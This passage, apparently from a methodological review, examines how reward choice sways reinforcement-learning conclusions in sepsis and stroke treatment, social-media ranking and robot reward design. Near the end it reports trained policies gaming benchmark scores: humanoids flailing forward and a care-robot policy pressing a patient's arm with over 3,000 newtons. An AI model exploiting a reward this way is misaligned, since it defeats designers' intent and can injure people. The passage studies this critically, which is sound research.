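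To see which model describes people better, the team taught online workers a delivery game with rewards stated in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step on an ordinary road cost $1. Each worker then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The final dataset contains 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects. Lower losses in the table mean better predictions, and the last column converts each loss into the approximate probability the model assigned to a subject's actual answer.

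| Model | Loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |
| Weighted mix of the three parts of regret | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret predicted the subjects' answers better than partial return did, but a mix of the two predicted them better still. The mix gave the value of the starting state only about half the weight that regret requires, so the subjects didn't quite follow either model. Rewards learned through the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often when samples were small, but both models' rewards produced it when samples were large.

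The 50 subjects were about a third of the 143 who took part. Knox and colleagues removed 58 people who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the game, then another 35 who had ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. They chose the quiz cut-off after looking at a histogram of the scores, to balance comprehension against keeping enough data. The rules are reasonable and clearly stated, but they could affect the comparison, because the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions and the rules keep the people most likely to do so. A different cut-off might have widened or narrowed the gap between the models.

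The sheep rule also uses people's preferences to decide whose preferences count. That makes sense in a game where the researchers have just taught people the reward. But in a chat log, where the reward is unknown, an analyst who discarded users for making "irrational" choices would be building into the finding an opinion about what users ought to want.

The team also worked against their own model by collecting a second round of data designed to help partial return, which had produced worse-than-random driving in the first round. They used both rounds in their main results.

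### When the ambiguity is harmless

Whether it matters that several rewards fit the data depends on what the analyst wants to use the reward for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise. The ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that would have produced the same data give the same answer to the analyst's question.

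Many kinds of data pass this test when the goal is to find the best policy in the environment that produced the data. They include optimal behaviour, scores for whole trajectories, and comparisons in which people make mistakes of a particular kind. In the clarifying-question example, asking the question first is best under both r and r′, so a designer could use either.

Comparisons without mistakes are an exception. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10 points. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 points, and −0.5 if it is 9. In both cases, someone who always picks the better outcome will rank the prize above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, so these rankings don't show whether to gamble. If the person makes more mistakes when two outcomes are close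 in value, the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the outcomes are. This works only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues caution that their results depend heavily on that formula.

An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can also be harmful in another. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for X and 0 for Y, 0 and 10, or 5 and 5 all average 5, so they lead to the same behaviour. If X becomes nine times as likely as Y, the averages become 9, 1 and 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on which outcome occurs, a reward inferred from behaviour can be almost unconstrained wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones. A company that infers what users want from how they behaved with last year's chatbot could therefore be badly wrong about what they want from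 next year's.

Claims about values face the hardest version of the test, because they are claims about what the reward is. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between all possible fragments of behaviour, including single steps, would pass even this test and determine the reward for everything that can happen, provided that people's mistakes follow the formula. Chatbot preference data fall far short of this, since people usually compare only complete answers to the same prompt.

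### Ways to narrow the choice

One reply is to assume more about how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the relationship between preferences and behaviour is too complex for any simple model to get right. The experiment by Knox and colleagues suggests a partial answer. Researchers can test such models where they know the reward, and a wrong model may still be close enough to be useful. Applying the best-performing model to a chat log requires the further assumption that people judge their own conversations much as they judged the delivery van in the experiment.

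Another reply is to observe the same people in different situations. If the patient who chose A could also choose a new drug that scores 0.7 on symptoms and 0.4 on weight, the new drug would be better than A for any δ above 0.33. Switching would show that δ is between 0.33 and 0.43, and staying with A would show that it is below 0.33. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume that people choose with a particular kind of randomness, and prove that sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, can then determine the reward up to a constant.

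In the clarifying-question example, observing users in a hurry, who have a different discount factor, would show which reward is right, as long as being in a hurry doesn't change what people want. If a hurried user's γ is 0.5, the fuller answer is worth 8 × 0.5, or 4, under r, so the user takes the quick answer worth 5. Under r′, the question and fuller answer are together worth 9 − 1, or 8, so the user still chooses the question.

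This test doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a planner that ignores rewards can fit behaviour in every environment. An analyst with a finished log also can't arrange new situations.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of feedback also reduces the ambiguity if each rules out rewards that the other leaves open. They add that, within one environment, most sources leave similar ambiguities. For the chatbot, a useful second source would be users' ratings of the clarifying question alone, given before they see any answer. If users rate on the same scale as the reward, a rating near 0 would favour r and one near 9 would favour r′. The company would have to collect those ratings from new sessions.

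## Do conclusions from one log change with the reward?

Knowing which reward is right matters only if reasonable rewards lead to different decisions. MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, is a good test of how often they do. For about ten years, research groups have used it to learn policies for treating sepsis, often with different rewards.

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about how much of each to give. Most of the studies sort the doses of each treatment into five levels, so a policy chooses among 25 combinations every hour or every four hours.

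### How the groups scored a patient's stay

The simplest reward comes from the AI Clinician, which Komorowski's group published in 2018. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the reward as 100 points if the patient survives, minus 100 if the patient dies, and zero at every earlier step. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) lists the AI Clinician among several studies that reported better outcomes than doctors achieved.

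Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, wanted feedback at every step, so they included two measures of illness in the reward. These were the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Each one-point rise in SOFA subtracts 0.125 from the reward, and a change in lactate adds −2 × tanh(change), which stays between −2 and 2. Survival adds 15 and death subtracts 15. If lactate rises from 2 to 3, the penalty is 1.52, about the same as for a 12-point rise in SOFA. Raghu and colleagues chose these weights after trying several, to keep the intermediate rewards from outweighing the final one. They reported that their policy could improve on doctors' treatment. Among moderately ill patients, deaths were least common when the doctors' doses matched the policy's,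 but this was not true of the sickest patients. They also warned that their estimates of the policy's value might be unreliable.

Peng's group based the reward on the change in a patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days. The reward is the fall in the log-odds of death, so it is −0.54 when the predicted risk rises from 20% to 30%. Without discounting, the intermediate predictions cancel when the rewards are added up, and the total depends only on the first and last predictions. A program trained this way therefore learns to lower the final predicted risk.

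The discount factor matters too. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) sets it at 0.7 to emphasise immediate effects, so a reward ten steps away counts for less than 3% of its value. At 0.99, a common setting, the same reward would count for 90%. In simulation, the learned policy scored −5.33 and the doctors' policy −5.59. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* still uses organ failure and lactate in its reward, combined with survival, and again reports higher estimated returns for the learned policy than for the doctors'.

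These claims don't contradict each other, since each concerns a different reward. A hospital would still have a problem if the policies recommended different doses for the same patient.

### What Lu and colleagues changed

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, tested this on 7,956 MIMIC patients. They started from a typical design, with hourly records from the first 72 hours in intensive care and a reward like Peng's, and varied one choice at a time. They trained each version five times from different random starting points. Because estimates of a policy's value are noisy and can be biased, they mainly compared the doses the policies recommended.

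Their alternative reward looks much further ahead. It uses the natural logarithm and depends on whether the patient lives for a year:

- alive after a year: log(1 + (M − Y)/C)
- dead within a year: log(1 + H/8,760)

M is the worst possible SOFA score, Y is the patient's score at the end of the stay, and H is the number of hours survived. The weight C controls how much organ function matters among survivors. With C = 1, the reward is 3.04 for a survivor who leaves with a score of 4 and 2.40 for one who leaves with a score of 14. With C = 100, the rewards are 0.18 and 0.10.

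Lu and colleagues intended a large C to make the reward depend only on survival time. But under the printed formula with C = 100, a patient who dies after six months receives 0.41, while no survivor can receive more than 0.22. The formula therefore rewards some deaths more than survival, though their code may have differed from it.

Policies trained on long-term rewards recommended more aggressive treatment at every value of C tested. At C = 100, the long-term policy recommended the maximum dose of fluid 40% of the time. Doctors gave the maximum dose in about 10% of hours, and the policy trained on the short-term reward recommended it in 13%. The long-term policies also varied more from one restart to the next, so some of the difference between rewards may come from unstable training.

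Even with the short-term reward, the policy withheld vasopressors in 27% to 48% of hours depending on the restart, yet the estimated values were similar. An analyst looking only at those values would have had no good reason to prefer one policy to another.

Researchers usually keep the best restart, which they also select using the same log. In the baseline design, the restarts had an average estimated value of 2.9 and a maximum of 3.8. Reporting the maximum exaggerates the policy's value for the same reason that reporting the largest of 20 differences does. Lu and colleagues selected with an off-policy estimate for the short-term reward, but this wasn't feasible for the long-term rewards, so they had to use the network's own prediction of its performance.

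Other choices mattered at least as much as the reward. The table shows the results Lu and colleagues got when they kept the short-term reward but changed the network that summarises a patient's history, or left past treatments out of that history.

| Policy | Hours with no vasopressor | Hours with top fluid dose | Average estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 84% | 10% | |
| Baseline | 40% | 13% | 2.9 |
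| Different network | 23% | 8% | 3.6 |
| Baseline, past treatments left out | 0% | 38% | 3.7 |
| Different network, past treatments left out | 1% | 60% | 9.8 |

The last policy has by far the highest estimated value, so anyone who tried all four designs and kept the one with the highest estimate would have chosen it. It is also the most dangerous of the four, giving the maximum dose of both treatments most of the time. The policies without a treatment history treated patients at every step, which Lu and colleagues call obviously harmful. They explain that without a record of past doses, the program can't learn that excess fluid or vasopressors harm patients later.

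### Beating doctors is too easy

The problem goes beyond one algorithm. Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluations on MIMIC sepsis data, using several rewards, several algorithms and some policies that no doctor would follow. One reward was based on NEWS2, a score hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse.

On that reward, the doctors' treatment scored −4.39. A policy that chose doses at random scored −3.84 on weighted importance sampling, a version of the reweighting method used for off-policy evaluation. Three of the four reinforcement learning policies did worse than random. The doubly robust method, which combines reweighting with a model of the rewards, ranked the policies differently and placed a policy of always giving the maximum dose of both drugs second out of ten.

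Random dosing is very unlikely to be better than a doctor's judgment, so the evaluation must be wrong. A finding that a learned policy beats doctors under some reward is therefore weak evidence until the analyst shows that absurd policies lose under the same reward and estimator. The simulation in *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* passes this check, since random treatment scores −8.27, but a simulator learned from the log may have the same gaps as the log.

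### Seven rewards and seven death rates

*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) comes closest to varying the reward alone. Its log covered 14,012 MIMIC patients, of whom 14.5% died. Yu and Huang built rewards from three pairs of measurements: two versions of the SOFA score, blood pressure with lactate, and blood oxygen with clotting time. Using the pairs separately and together gave seven rewards. They set the weights by inverse reinforcement learning and estimated how many patients would have died under each resulting policy.

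| Measurements in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| Two SOFA scores | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Blood oxygen and clotting time | 14.7% |
| SOFA scores, blood pressure and lactate | 14.1% |
| SOFA scores, blood oxygen and clotting time | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Doctors | 14.5% |

Depending on the reward, an analyst using this one log could report that reinforcement learning would save about three patients in every hundred or lead to almost three more deaths. Yu and Huang also estimate each policy's value, and the highest, which they print in bold, belongs to the policy with 11.3% mortality. In their abstract, they stress that the proposed methods find better treatment policies than the doctors'. Average mortality across the seven rewards is 14.0%, only half a percentage point below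 the doctors' rate. To their credit, they published all seven results, so readers can work this out.

The pattern is also hard to explain medically. Blood pressure and lactate alone gave the worst policy, and blood oxygen and clotting time alone gave one slightly worse than the doctors', yet combining the two pairs gave the best. Adding the SOFA scores made the policy worse. The measurements may complement each other, but training differences like those between Lu's restarts could produce a similar pattern. The table's margins of error, about half a percentage point, are too small to explain a six-point range by themselves.

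Blood oxygen and clotting time are on the list because a decision tree identified them as the measurements most closely connected with death in the MIMIC data. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but it means the reward was chosen partly from the same log that was later used to judge the policy.

### A false gain that correction would have missed

Choosing among many rewards produces lucky results, but a reward can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to luck. Rhee studied 44,894 stroke patients in a Korean registry and designed 14 rewards for policies that choose drugs to prevent blood clots. Most were based on disability three months after the stroke, and Rhee's analysis concentrates on six.

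Disability at three months depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. Since doctors also treat severe strokes differently, a policy can look good because of which patients got which drugs. To check for this, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information unrelated to treatment, then used only the difference between predicted and actual disability as the reward. The reward is positive for a patient predicted to score 4 on the disability scale who ends at 3, but zero for a patient predicted to score 1 who ends at 1, even though the second patient is healthier.

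| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, minus prediction | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early deterioration, each minus prediction | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, minus prediction | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

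All three significant gains disappear once the reward accounts for the patient's prognosis. A standard correction for trying 14 rewards would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0036, and the gains of 0.0101 and 0.0133 would both still be significant. The correction addresses chance, but these gains come from a bias that would remain with ten times as many patients. An analyst who had fixed the reward in advance could have made the same mistake.

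Rhee's adjustment may remove up to 27% of the real benefit of treatment, by Rhee's more cautious estimate. The p-values may also be too small, because they come from 15 training runs on overlapping sets of patients. Neither problem changes the practical answer much, since the largest gain in the table is 8% of the smallest difference that patients would notice, which is about 0.167 on this scale. Whether the policy is "significantly better than doctors" depends on the reward, but under all six rewards the estimated gain is too small for patients to notice.

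The stroke data also support the warning about restarts. When Rhee used the networks to estimate the value of their own policies, the estimates were 5 to 131 times as high as those from a separate evaluation method.

### Similar survival, different recoveries

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used 25,370 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database. They compared three rewards, based on survival, on SOFA and lactate, and on NEWS2, with a fourth that they learned from discharge summaries. To learn it, they used a language model to rate the patient's course in each summary from 1 to 5, turned the ratings into preferences between patients, and fitted a reward with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then trained a policy on each of the four rewards with the same algorithm and settings,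 so the reward was the only intended difference.

Tan and colleagues argue that the policies' estimated values can't be meaningfully compared, because each is in the units of a different reward. They instead measured how far the doctors' doses were from each policy's recommendations, and whether patients did worse as that distance grew. An increase of one standard deviation in distance was associated with about 62% higher odds of death for the policy trained on discharge summaries, and about 65% for the policies trained on the survival reward and on the SOFA and lactate reward. The choice among these three rewards therefore made almost no difference to the association with mortality.

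Patients whose treatment was closer to the discharge-summary policy spent more days without organ support and came out of shock sooner, and these associations were stronger than for the other policies. These patients also received less fluid and fewer vasopressors. The policies ranked in the same order among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, though the associations were weaker.

This evaluation has its own weakness, which is that it can make a useless policy look good. If a policy never gives treatment, its distance from the doctors' decisions is the dose they gave. Doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, so greater distance will be associated with death even though the policy is useless. Tan and colleagues adjust for how ill patients were at the start, but patients can deteriorate later. The discharge-summary policy favours minimal treatment for less severely ill patients, so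 this problem could explain some of its good results. The team included a random policy as a check, and it showed only weak or inconsistent associations. A no-treatment policy would have been a more informative check, and Luo and colleagues had already used one.

Tan and colleagues describe their results as associations, not effects, but the results suggest why studies that vary the reward can seem to disagree. Policies can look similar on survival but differ in how much treatment patients go through, so someone who compares only deaths will conclude that the reward hardly matters.

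### What people click and what they say they want

Outside medicine, the clearest case is an audit of Twitter's feed by Milli and colleagues (2025), *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and shares. Milli and colleagues compared the posts in users' personalised feeds with those they would have seen in reverse chronological order, and asked the users about both.

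The ranking algorithm showed people more emotional posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users said such posts made them feel worse about the other side. They didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them. An analyst with only the engagement log would have concluded that the ranking gave people more of what they valued, but the users' answers don't support that for political posts.

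Milli and colleagues preregistered the audit, which makes it unlikely that they found this disagreement by searching through many measures. They also found that ranking the feed by users' stated preferences instead would reduce anger and hostility, but might also show people fewer views from the other side. Someone who thinks a good feed should expose people to opposing views could therefore object to both rankings.

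The researchers had to ask users for their stated preferences, because the engagement log didn't contain them.

### Settling the question for a given log

For the 1,000 chat sessions, comparing direct and hedged answers under all 20 rewards is enough, because the company assigned the answers at random.

Hospital records require more work, because the policies under study recommend treatments that the doctors often didn't give. An analyst would first need to state the conclusion precisely enough that a different reward could overturn it. For example, "Patients with a SOFA score below 5 should get vasopressors more often than they do now" can be checked against the policy learned with each reward, while "Reinforcement learning improves sepsis care" is too vague.

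The next step is to train a policy on each reward several times, with the same data and algorithm. If two restarts with the same reward disagree as much as two policies with different rewards, training is unstable and the analyst can't yet say much about the reward. Lu's five restarts revealed this problem but were probably too few to measure it well.

The analyst should then score every policy under every reward, not only the one it was trained on. Tan's objection doesn't apply here, because each comparison uses a single reward. With four rewards, this gives a table of 16 values. If the policy trained on survival also comes close to the best score for organ failure, lactate and NEWS2, the choice of reward hardly matters. If it does badly on one of them, the table shows what patients would be giving up. The same table should include random treatment, no treatment and maximum treatment. If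 any of these does well, the analyst has to fix the evaluation before drawing conclusions about the reward. The analyst should also apply Rhee's check to rewards based on patients' outcomes.

Lu and colleagues suggest looking for recommendations that stay the same across many reasonable designs, then asking specialists to judge them. This could identify some useful advice even when the policies otherwise disagree. But designs can agree because they share a fault. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, both networks that Lu and colleagues examined recommended vasopressors five to seven times as often as doctors gave them. The log contained few mildly ill patients who received high doses, and Lu and colleagues thought the advice was clearly harmful.

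## Does a reward picked for its results work elsewhere?

The sepsis researchers changed the reward but used the same records. People who design rewards for robots and games usually train a policy on a reward, watch how it behaves, revise the reward and train again, so each version produces new data. Studies of this practice show how a reward chosen for its good results performs with a different algorithm, different settings or a different task. They don't test the reuse of a fixed log, so they can't show what happens when an analyst scores the same 1,000 chat sessions in 20 ways.

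Picking a reward for its results is very common. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and learned through correspondence how eight of the rewards were designed. In all eight, the designers had adjusted the terms or weights by hand until the car drove well enough.

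Knox and colleagues see a particular danger for comparisons between algorithms. Suppose a team tunes a reward while developing algorithm A, then trains a rival, B, on the same reward. If A does better, that may be because the team fitted the reward to A. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune extra rewards for progress, provided these stay separate from the reward that defines the task. A designer may also change the task reward after watching a policy and realising the original reward measured the wrong thing.

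### Fitting a reward to one set-up

Booth and colleagues borrow the idea of overfitting from prediction, where a model can fit its training examples well and still do badly on new ones. They start from a task metric M, which measures what the designer actually wants, such as whether a robot reached its goal. A learning context is an algorithm, its settings and an environment. A reward r₁ is overfitted to a set of contexts D₁ if some other reward r₂ does worse in D₁ but better across a wider range of contexts D:

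E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁] and E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

E[M | r, D] is the average task score of policies trained on reward r in the contexts D. Suppose policies trained on r₁ score 90 with algorithm A and 20 with algorithm B, while those trained on r₂ score 80 and 70. A designer who tests only with A will choose r₁, even though r₂ has the higher average across both algorithms (75 versus 55).

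Whether this matters depends on the claim. If nobody will ever use B, r₁ is the better choice, and the policy it produced is as good as its score. But it would be wrong to tell other people that r₁ is the better reward in general.

### Food, water and 5,196 rewards

Booth and colleagues tested how often this happens in a small simulated grid called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The task score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

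A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1. After they dropped rewards that would obviously keep the agent at the water, 5,196 remained. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each state. They ranked the rewards by total task score over training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. Comparing algorithms took much longer, so for that they used 107 rewards written by people.

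| What changed | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor, from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate, from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |
| Algorithm, from PPO to A2C | 0.25 | 63% |
| Algorithm, the other five pairs | −0.08 to 0.13 | 46% to 57% |

The learning rate controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. The last column leaves out ties, and random guessing would give 50%. So knowing that one reward beat another at a discount factor of 0.99 is almost no help in predicting which would win at 0.8. For example, one reward led to roughly 94,000 well-fed steps over all of training at 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

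Some of this disagreement may have other causes. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best under a given reward, so a reward that described the task correctly at 0.99 may describe it wrongly at 0.5. Training results also vary by chance. Booth and colleagues singled out one reward because its results differed so much between two algorithms, scoring 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C over ten runs each. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still very large, but it had nearly halved, as one would expect of a result chosen for being extreme. A second batch of runs with identical settings would show how much of the disagreement in the table is due to chance.

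*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) checks this independently in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The researchers varied one reward weight and one training setting at a time, testing 100 values of each and training ten times for every combination. The best weight on distance from the landing pad depended strongly on the training settings. The best weight on speed depended on them less, and the best weight on tilting hardly at all. Some parts of a reward therefore carry over to other training settings much better than others.

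Dierkes and colleagues also compared ways of tuning a simulated humanoid to walk as far as possible. With one of their two algorithms, the standard set-up scored 3,273. Tuning only the reward raised the score to 5,284, tuning only the training settings raised it to 4,881, and tuning both raised it to 6,033. They retrained each winning set-up ten times from new random starts, so a single lucky run doesn't explain the gains. Choosing a reward is harder when it has to work with several algorithms. In *LERO* (2025), a reward written by a language model raised one multi-agent algorithm's performance by 33% on one task, but it may have conflicted with the way another algorithm divides credit among the agents.

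### Thirty people try it

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward for Hungry Thirsty. They call the participants experts, though seven were advanced undergraduates, and anyone who had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth could qualify. Each person had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Nearly all added rewards for things like drinking, although every available algorithm could learn from the task score alone.

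Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted by the study's measure. Each had discarded a reward that clearly beat their final choice on at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, then submitted another that scored 1,031.

That 68% probably makes people's choices look worse than they were. The final choice had to hold up against every reward the person had tried, on all three algorithms. If three algorithms ranked four rewards independently, a reward picked at random would come first on all three only once in 64 tries. The threshold for "clearly beat" was also low, at 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or four steps in each 200-step episode. The DDQN average in the earlier example moved by more than 90,000 points when Booth and colleagues repeated the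 runs, so luck may account for some of the 15 cases. The result shows that people's choices carried over poorly, but not that they would have done better by sticking with their first idea.

The other main finding doesn't depend on luck in training, because Booth and colleagues computed the best possible policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it solved the task. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of participants had written a reward that failed to describe the task. The program moved the food and water for every new agent, and only a third of the possible placements put them in opposite corners, so someone who tested their final reward once would probably not have seen it fail.

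Most participants made the same mistake of rating how good each state was. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. An agent adds up its rewards, so it can collect 0.3 at every step by standing at the water and drinking forever, even though the ranking of states is fairly sensible. Anyone who inferred the designer's values from this reward would conclude that the designer wanted the agent to drink.

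### Letting a language model search

Much of this revision is now automatic. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards as code, a program trained a policy on each, and GPT-4 revised the one with the best task score. Five separate searches of five rounds each produced up to 400 rewards per task.

The rewards the search picked matched or beat those written by human specialists on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks. Ma and colleagues trained new policies for this comparison, so the result doesn't depend on luck in a single training run. They used one algorithm with fixed settings that suited the human rewards, which may have put the search at a disadvantage. This is good evidence that the search works here, but it doesn't show whether the same rewards would still match or beat the human ones with another algorithm.

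Searches like this depend heavily on selecting the best candidates. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average candidate fails and that finding a good one takes many runs. In one round of a button-pressing task in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), eight rewards produced policies with success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

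That paper introduces a benchmark called BIRD, which runs different search methods with the same code and, in most cases, the same amount of training. The team compared six published methods on 21 tasks. A method called REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and no other method consistently beat the rest. They then took 30 individual design choices, such as showing the language model its earlier attempts or keeping a larger population of rewards, and switched each one on in up to three of the methods. Only four clearly helped:

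- judging each candidate by the version of its policy that scored highest on the candidate's own reward during training
- summarising the feedback to the language model
- ranking candidates by task success
- including four turns of history in the prompt

Luck could have produced some of these four successes. If a choice has no effect, its 95% interval will lie entirely above zero about 2.5% of the time, so 30 such choices would yield 0.75 apparent successes on average. If the tests were independent, four or more would occur in fewer than 1% of such studies. But the tests share baselines, so a baseline that happened to do badly would make many choices look helpful at once. Some of the four are probably real, but quite possibly one isn't. Many of the other 26 came from methods that had reported good results elsewhere, so a published success is little guarantee that a method will work in a new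 setting.

### A recipe from 24 tries

The BIRD team next reported the kind of search that designers usually do in private. They started from a published method called RDA, tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks, and stopped when the last one led RDA by 0.21 on a success scale from 0 to 1. The width of their intervals suggests that even if none of the 24 configurations were better than RDA, the best would lead it by about 0.1 through luck. The last configuration also had more training than most of the others, which makes its lead over them hard to interpret.

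One false lead shows why the number of tries matters. The second configuration beat RDA by 0.13, with an interval that excluded zero. Among other changes, it added a check to screen out bad rewards before training. Two close variants then scored 0.00 and −0.01 relative to RDA, and the check had rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. A team that stopped after two tries could have published the check as an improvement.

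The final recipe did better than that. The team tested it on all 21 tasks, along with a second version that differed only in how it ranked candidates. The two versions placed first and second overall, and still did when the team left out either the four tasks used for the search or all seven tasks it counted as part of development. This is the best evidence in this area that something picked for its results can work elsewhere.

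The final test was limited because the remaining tasks came from the same four suites and the same language model wrote all the rewards. Four of the test tasks had also been used in the study of 30 design choices, and one of the recipe's five additions was the choice that helped most clearly in that study. If that result guided the recipe, the test tasks weren't entirely new. Excluding one task that every method solved, one of the recipe's two versions had the best average on 12 of 20 tasks, the two versions tied for best on one, and older methods were best on seven.

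The method of searching for rewards carried over to other tasks, but it has to produce a new reward for each one. None of this shows that a particular reward would work on a task it wasn't written for.

### High scores and strange behaviour

All these comparisons rely on the benchmark's own score. To check that score, two members of the BIRD team watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated how fully the policy in each clip completed its task.

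| Group of tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies (MuJoCo) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Care robots (Assistax) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid robots (HumanoidBench) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The humanoid results are the most worrying. Nine of the 67 clips of learned humanoid policies scored at least 75% of the benchmark's success mark for walking or crawling, but raters found the movement unnatural in all nine, with the robots flailing their way forward. The team also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned similar scores.

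On the care tasks, both the benchmark's score and the raters may sometimes have been wrong. Raters' judgments were more favorable than the benchmark's score, partly because the camera often didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

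There were only two raters, and both had a stake in the results because they helped write the paper. They also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). Still, other people would be very unlikely to call the humanoids' movement walking. Ma and colleagues had found a milder gap of the same kind. They showed 20 people videos of two running robots, one trained on the highest-scoring reward and one on a reward revised with written human feedback. Most preferred the second, which ran a little slower but more steadily.

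The winning rewards generally didn't get closer to the benchmark's own reward during a search. The BIRD team measured this distance with a method that ignores potential shaping. Across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance fell clearly in one and rose clearly in ten. It was also almost unrelated to how well the policies scored. Quite different rewards can train good policies, so winning a search is poor evidence that a reward describes what anyone wanted.

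### Judging a reward before training

If choosing a reward by its trained policies fits it to one algorithm, the reward can instead be judged without training anything. Knox and colleagues did this for nine published driving rewards by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. Even under the stricter of the other two, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk teenagers do.

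Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this kind of check into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward's totals give a second ranking, and the score is Kendall's tau between the two:

(P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y) )

P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

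Suppose a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who arrives safely on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4 per trip. The reward ranks this driver above a parked car, but most people would choose the parked car. That is one disagreement among the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

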